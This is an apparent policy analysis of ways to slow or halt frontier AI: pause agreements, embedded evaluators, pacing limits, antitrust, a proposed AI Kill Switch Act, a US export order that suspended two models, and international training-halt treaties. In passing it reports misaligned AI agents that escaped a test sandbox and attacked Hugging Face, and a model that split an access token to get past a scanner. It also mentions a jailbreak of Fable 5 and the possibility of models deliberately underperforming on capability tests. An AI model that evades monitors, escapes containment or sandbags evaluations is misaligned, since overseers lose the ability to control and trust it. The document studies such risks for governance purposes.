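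The result can change if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose both agree to pause for a year, and each will resume as soon as it learns that the other is breaking the agreement. A company that keeps to the agreement gets 36 over the year. One that secretly continues gets 4 a month until its rival finds out, and 1 a month after that. It gets 48 if the rival never finds out, but only 15 if the rival finds out after a month. With these numbers, a company gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

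Checks have to be much faster if a secret lead is very valuable. If AI systems did most of the research, and a month's head start were worth 30 instead of 4, a company would gain by cheating unless its rival noticed within about 25 days. A fixed end date also weakens the agreement, because nobody can retaliate against a company that cheats in the last month. It may be better to end a pause when the companies have met agreed conditions.

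Some races have a different structure. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express by the public policy professional Aditya Sinha, describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and doubts about whether the prize exists. Sometimes both players pause or both race. In other cases the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, or each would like to pause but fears the other won't. Seeing what the other player is doing helps most when this fear is the only obstacle to pausing. If continuing alone were worth 2 in the table instead of 4, a company that could see its rival pausing would have no reason to continue. But a company that expects the winner to take everything may race even if it can see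 exactly what its rival is doing.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a dangerous test result at one company could stop similar work at all of them. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop new biological weapons.
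2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other companies, which do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
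5. The companies resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Companies in the scheme could not publish the weights of frontier models, because they would be unable to restrict access afterwards. Alaga and Schuett also advise companies to plan how else they would use their chips during a pause and to avoid promising release dates.

A pause across AI companies could take four forms. In the first, companies pause voluntarily, under public pressure alone. In the second, they agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests models from several companies, which all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A shared auditor could pass on warnings without the competitors having to talk to one another, which might avoid some antitrust problems.

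Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But they don't specify how dangerous the capabilities must be or which models count as similar, and a real case would depend on both. After OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, for example, coordinated pausing could have required OpenAI to stop work on the model instead of releasing it, and Anthropic to decide whether Mythos 5 was similar enough to restrict. Coordinated pausing also reverses the exception in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that lets a rival's dangerous model justify weaker safeguards.

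With a shared trigger, one company's false alarm also pauses the others. If five companies each raised two false alarms a year, every company would face up to ten needless pauses instead of two. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, although that would make the companies more likely to miss a dangerous model.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026)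 objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop.

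Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. This would provide the visibility that a conditional slowdown needs. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

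In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the companies could set checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer could continue. The companies could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

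Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to set a pace because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Since laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards now, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Sinha writes that Amodei envisions four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping welcomed the essay.

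### Commitments since September

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also endorsed a version of the idea. Sinha notes that none of these endorsements specified a rate.

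By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing an Anthropic risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

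The secrecy about architecture could matter because critics have asked whether a new design made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Evaluators would struggle to answer that without seeing the design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but thinks neither has fully delivered employee-like access. METR and Redwood Research have completed their pilot review at OpenAI.

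Anthropic has also begun to slow some of its work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes the company's measures as first steps towards the laws Amodei proposes. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues and that the company will extend the delay if its security and alignment work falls short. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others.

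*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that he calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It adds that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic presents its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The two leading companies have both accepted evaluators, but no rival has publicly agreed to match Anthropic's delay.

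### Ways to set a pace

Companies that agree to slow down must decide what to limit.

| Limit on | What it controls | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The scale of training and experiments | Label research as safety work or customer service |
| Time between models | How soon a new model can help build the next | Make many small updates, none large enough to count |
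| AI research agents | The amount of automated research | Run fewer but faster agents, or hire an outside firm |
| Progress without safety measures | Which models a company may train or release | Choose easy tests |

Computing power is relatively easy to count, but a cap on it becomes weaker as methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much effective training after three years. A cut in computing power also slows progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If each step took ten times as much, a company left with 5% of its computing power for training would fall only about 1.3 steps short of what it could otherwise have reached.

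Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff may not use the model for research to make the next generation more capable, though they may use it for safety and security. Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The effect of waiting to use a new model in research depends on how much the model speeds up the work. Suppose it doubles the speed, and building its successor takes 120 days with its help. During a 14-day wait, researchers would use the old model and lose a week, so the work would take 127 days. A 90-day wait would extend it to 165 days. If later models cut the work to 30 days, the previous model could finish it in 60, before a 90-day wait ended. The new model would then play no part in building its successor. Because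 the wait becomes more restrictive as automation speeds up, it is a promising limit on recursive self-improvement, provided someone checks what counts as safety research.

A limit on the total computing power that agents use for AI research would be harder to evade than a limit on the number of agents, though limiting the number seems more direct. It is hard to say what counts as one agent, because an agent can start others. Agents also differ in speed, and 100 that work ten times as fast can do as much as 1,000 slower ones.

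Safety conditions slow a company only when its precautions fall behind its models' capabilities. Amodei prefers them to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI, he would let an agency block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. But someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough. AI Futures Project considers rules based on risk assessment more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence than rules about how companies divide their computing power. thezvi worries that a company could also game the required risk reports. Even if the developer were honest, a model could avoid being blocked by deliberately doing badly on a capability test.

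Combining a waiting period with safety conditions seems best. The wait gives evaluators time to study a new model even if their tests miss something, and the conditions stop a company from simply waiting for the period to end.

### Speedometers

A limit on the rate of progress also requires a way to measure progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The available measures show that AI is improving quickly, but they would be poorly suited to enforcing a limit.

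METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours, about the level that matters most, are unreliable with its current tasks.

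The result also depends heavily on the required success rate. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The estimate was based on only 14 samples. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave the same model 5 hours and 20 minutes on a revised set of tasks, and in March a correction by METR lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Under an agreement that capped horizons at five hours, the unchanged model would have complied in December, exceeded the cap in January and possibly complied again in March.

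Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into its Capabilities Index, which makes different models easier to compare. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra*. But a rise of ten points could come from better mathematics or from better hacking. An index like this also misses models that companies keep to themselves, which are the most likely to be used to build their successors.

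Anthropic's measure comes closest to what a limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Claude models made the ratings behind this estimate, and a company bound by a limit would have a reason to report a low figure. Embedded evaluators could make the measure more credible by rating a random sample of projects themselves, using the same definitions at every company.

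### Antitrust law

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Under the Sherman Act, courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as unlawful whatever their purpose. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an output restriction, in which case a safety justification is unlikely to save it. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids led to dangerous work.

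Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers of antitrust law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports. Sacks is right that any company can legally slow down by itself, but the payoff table shows why it may not want to.

Companies can do a lot without an antitrust waiver. Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors, and that a court would view joint safety research very differently from a joint promise to slow down, as long as each company sets its own timetable. Existing law only partly protects such research. Legislation is the safer way to set a binding limit on pace, because companies would be following the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

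### Self-interest and independence

A slowdown could also protect the companies that are ahead. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a way to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic would accept a burden and then ask governments to impose it on everyone else. Townhall argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits but startups cannot.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) answers part of this charge. Embedded evaluators cost money and restrict managers' freedom, so accepting them is a credible signal. The other two steps deserve more suspicion because they make demands on governments and competitors. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which protects small startups but not a competitor about to reach the frontier. Townhall also complained that the September essay ignored liability for harm. In November, Amodei wrote that complying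 with AI regulation should not shield a company from being sued. A rule that helps Anthropic commercially may still reduce risk, so the better test is whether the rule would be worth having if a rival had proposed it.

The independence of the evaluators is a more serious problem. Sacks accuses METR of being intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, and METR keeps its embedded team's work separate even from its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic. But, as Sinha points out, bank examiners work for the supervisor, while Anthropic chooses its evaluators and sets the terms of their access. An industry body that wrote the standards would have the same conflict of interest. A law could require all frontier companies to pay into a common fund and let a public agency assign the evaluators,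 so no company could replace one it disliked.

### Companies outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement can also fail if one company never joins. If four companies slow down and a fifth does not, the fifth gains customers and may take the lead, which gives the others a reason to leave the agreement. A national law would solve this within one country, but not for competitors abroad.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind US companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Chinese companies learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes obtain secrets. If US companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy.

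If the US lead is six months and US companies halve their speed, Chinese companies would catch up in a year at full speed, or in two years if they slowed to three-quarters speed because they had less to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. US companies could therefore slow down somewhat without China, but by less if Chinese companies learn to make more progress by themselves.

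## Government orders to slow or shut down AI systems

A government with the legal power can stop even a company that would never join a voluntary agreement. Congress has not passed a law for this purpose, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export rules to stop two of Anthropic's models. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their own models and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it, rather than give the government a switch of its own, as Anadolu explains.

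### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 50,000 chips. Because the limit is set in dollars, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied if chip rental prices halved.

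The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The bill would therefore not cover a laboratory that has a very capable model but sells nothing. It is also unclear whether DHS would count revenue separately for each model or for all of a company's large models together. If DHS counted each model separately, one released in June 2026 would have had no revenue in 2025, and the bill could not cover it until January 2027. If DHS counted them together, OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify at once. DHS could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

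### What a company must be able to do

Each company would have to keep the ability to:

- stop inference;
- end all users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as also requiring the ability to throttle a system. Under the bill's text, however, DHS would only have to consider requiring milder measures, such as cutting a model's speed or computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. If a company can only switch a model off completely, officials facing a moderate danger have to either shut it down or leave it running unrestricted.

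None of the four abilities refers to training, so the bill is mainly a brake on models already in use. It also requires no drills, and the shutdown standards that DHS would publish within 180 days would be voluntary.

### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
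- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights without permission.

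The thresholds are very uneven, since unintended behaviour counts only if it causes a disaster, while a single hidden action is enough to count as concealment. One of OpenAI's models split an access token to get past a scanner, which would arguably count as concealment if it happened outside a test, even though it hurt nobody.

All four triggers require an incident, so DHS could not act on a test result such as Astra's Critical rating for hacking.

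### How DHS would issue and enforce an order

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, from suspending an account to a full shutdown.
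3. The company complies, preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users as far as it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. DHS verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. DHS reports the incident and the order to Congress.

The independent check is one of the bill's best features. OpenAI reported a complete shutdown in July but had missed one version, which an inspector comparing different records might have found sooner.

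A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would be treated as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it, so a model could stay off long after the company had repaired the fault.

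DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. These fines may be too small to deter the largest companies. If an order stopped a model that brings in half of a company's $50 billion annual earnings, the company would lose about $68 million a day by obeying, more than three times the maximum fine. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

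The bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is sensible for a fault found during a drill, but it might also excuse a switch that failed in an emergency.

### Where the bill stands

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late October, PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed ten Democratic and two Republican cosponsors and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take office on 3 January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

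Its prospects may improve in the new Congress. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need Republican votes in both chambers to override a presidential veto.

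Some lawmakers also want to stop development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban the training, modification or first release of models above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. An H100 chip doing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take about 7 million hours to reach that threshold, at a cost of about $14 million. The ban would therefore start at roughly a seventh of the AI Kill Switch Act's spending threshold, and it would apply without an incident having occurred.

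### Whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack began during one of OpenAI's hacking tests, and the bill excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu concludes that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the law, and Broadband Breakfast leaves the question open.

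DHS could argue that the test ended once the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing", and that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks. OpenAI's reading seems closer to the bill's wording, so the bill probably would not have applied.

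A second difficulty is that OpenAI had not released the prototype. The bill applies only if a company offers "such technology" to others. The prototype would be exempt if that phrase means the same model, but covered if it means any sufficiently expensive model, because OpenAI's commercial products would then meet the condition. This difficulty alone would not have prevented DHS from intervening, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the attack.

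Without the testing exclusion, the attack would have met the definition of loss of control, since the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. Even then, an order would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

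The exclusion would also cover the Medicare breach and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models, which all happened during tests or evaluations. Excluding tests is reasonable because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown and shouldn't have to treat every success as a national emergency. Lawmakers could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that an attack on an outsider would count even if it began during a test.

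### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, reports that the models were offline by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

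The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Anthropic could have limited the disruption if it had collected nationality data, which it had avoided doing to protect privacy. The order was partial, but the company could not apply it only to the users it covered, so the result was a worldwide shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would address part of this problem by requiring companies to be able to suspend particular users, but they would still need a way to know which users are foreign.

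The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 find software flaws and show how to exploit them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find (Rozenshtein, 2026).

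Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 in late June. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the standoff to a single filter that blocked the Amazon technique, after the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reviewed the safeguards. If one filter was enough, an order to add it would have been far less disruptive than a ban. But according to Sacks, the government had already asked for a fix.

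### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has often used them to control chip sales to China. Rozenshtein describes the Anthropic case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

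The letter's legal basis was uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter applied to all foreign nationals but cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

US law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable's users never received its weights; they sent questions to a server and got answers. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the rules did not already cover it.

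Commerce could argue that the answers themselves are controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. It could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review finds the distillation argument weak, because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exempt finished software even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, which Commerce lifted a week later.

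A government may be able to restrict an AI system without a formal order. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After Anthropic's experience, a company would have good reason to take such a request seriously.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses such a risk.

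| | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | EU AI Act | US export order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | A national security concern |
| Effect | Anything from suspending an account to a full shutdown | Changes to the model, or its restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | A ban on foreign users, which became a worldwide shutdown |
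| Challenge | The Secretary, then a US appeals court | EU courts | US courts |
| Maximum fine | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per wilful violation, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals |
| How it ends | Not specified | The Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider | Commerce decides |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of DHS's highest daily fine. The Commission could also act on a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard, as Commerce did with Fable, whereas DHS would have to wait for an incident before issuing an order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

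The European process is likely to be slower, since the Commission would normally gather evidence and hear from the company first. The Commission can also restrict a model only within the EU, so a company could keep selling it elsewhere. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, so OpenAI's prototype would probably have been outside the Commission's reach too, even if the attack had happened after August.

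### A false baseline of safety

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the main objections to the bill, mostly through Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. He expects companies to do no more than the law requires, which would give the public "a sort of false baseline of safety".

The bill's minimum is low. Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off two major products within hours, though no law had required it to prepare. A company could meet the bill's requirements and still be unable to find every agent that its models had started. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the bill's supporters, replies that no current law guarantees even this basic ability. A low minimum mainly helps with careless companies, and DHS could raise it in its yearly updates. Lieu also wants federal AI rules to set a minimum that states could exceed.

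Reason also describes concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident. However, the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The early date may explain why the text fits the attack so badly.

### Slowness in a fast incident

Thierer thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to respond immediately to a cyberattack. The timing of the July attack supports his view. OpenAI would have had to detect the attack and tell DHS, and three senior officials would have had to confer, all within the 11.5 hours between the agents' first theft of data and their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

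The sponsors' best answer is that the company would control the switch and could use it without waiting for DHS. A government order is more useful against a company that knows about a danger and refuses to act, where a delay of a day or two matters less. If Sacks's account is right, the Fable dispute was a case like this. To help with faster incidents, the bill would need a much shorter reporting deadline. The voluntary code of practice under the EU AI Act gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a third of the time the bill allows.

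### Misuse of the power

Thierer also fears that officials would abuse a mandatory kill switch, especially one for a technology that people use to communicate. In 2010, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies but abandoned the idea, partly because of the threat to free speech.

The Fable suspension makes this fear more credible. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite, but it is hard to tell whether it did when the power it used is so vague.

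Lieu's office presents the bill as a clear process to replace the "awkward" use of export law. It would define the trigger, require proportionality and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. But the definition of loss of control is broad enough that a hostile Secretary could probably find an example in any widely used agent. The same Secretary would hear the first appeal, and a court might take longer to rule than the 18 days that Fable was offline. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but voters can support requiring companies to have a switch without trusting a particular official to decide when they use it.

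Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bill would come closer to that if it required an independent technical body to confirm that an incident had occurred and made each order expire unless a judge extended it. US federal courts already limit emergency orders issued without hearing the other side to 14 days. They can extend an order once by the same length, or for longer if the other side agrees. A similar limit would let DHS act quickly but require it to justify a longer shutdown with evidence.

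### Competition from abroad

Finally, Thierer objects that US law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, instead expects companies that can monitor and stop their agents to release products faster and win customers in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

Beall's argument is plausible for the bill's everyday requirements, because maintaining a shutdown switch should cost a large company little. It is less convincing for a long shutdown, which would send customers to foreign models that were still running.

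## Plans for an international halt to frontier training

A national law can't stop a company from training its models in another country, so researchers have designed agreements under which states would jointly halt the training of more powerful models. Most of these plans restrict training, which is much harder to hide than running a finished model, and let finished models keep running.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A site with 100,000 chips fills large buildings and uses as much electricity as a small city, while eight chips fit in one server.

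A model is harder to stop once it has been trained, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training does. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and needs eight to run each copy. When training ends, the same chips can run 12,500 copies, and anyone who steals the weights can run another with only eight chips. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters all over the world.

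Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore wants governments to be able to stop training before anyone creates a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He defines this as a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, greatly help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. A model that is very good at AI research would qualify even if it were otherwise harmless. Barnett assumes that no existing model qualifies, so people could keep using today's models during a halt. His assumption is open to doubt now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for hacking and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. If one of these models already qualifies, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

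### The MIRI design

MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it until the work could proceed without catastrophic risk. The plan has six main parts:

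- States ban training runs above a training compute threshold. MIRI chose 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take one H100 chip about 700,000 hours.
- Owners move their AI chips into monitored data centres, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s.
- Monitoring equipment confirms that the chips are not doing forbidden training.
- Inspectors track newly made chips so that they go only to monitored data centres.
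- States restrict research that would weaken the ban, such as work on more efficient training or on training across many small clusters.
- Each state lets the others check all of this.

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times as much computation as the threshold allows, so nobody could train another GPT-4, although people could keep using far more capable models. A limit this low leaves room for training methods to improve before anyone could train a dangerous model within it.

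Some of the necessary tools already exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the technological readiness of more than 30 measures. "High" means a measure faces no technological hurdles, "medium" means implementing it would take significant effort, and "low" means it lacks a working prototype and important details.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
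|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Controlling the equipment and materials for making chips | Medium |
| Chips that can only run models | Medium |
| Defining and banning research that improves algorithms | Medium |
| Monitoring through features built into chips | Low |
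| Limiting or monitoring consumer chips | Low |

These ratings leave out politics. Barnett and colleagues also give a high rating to tracking the location and employer of key researchers, which many people would find intolerable.

### What the Compute Pause Button adds

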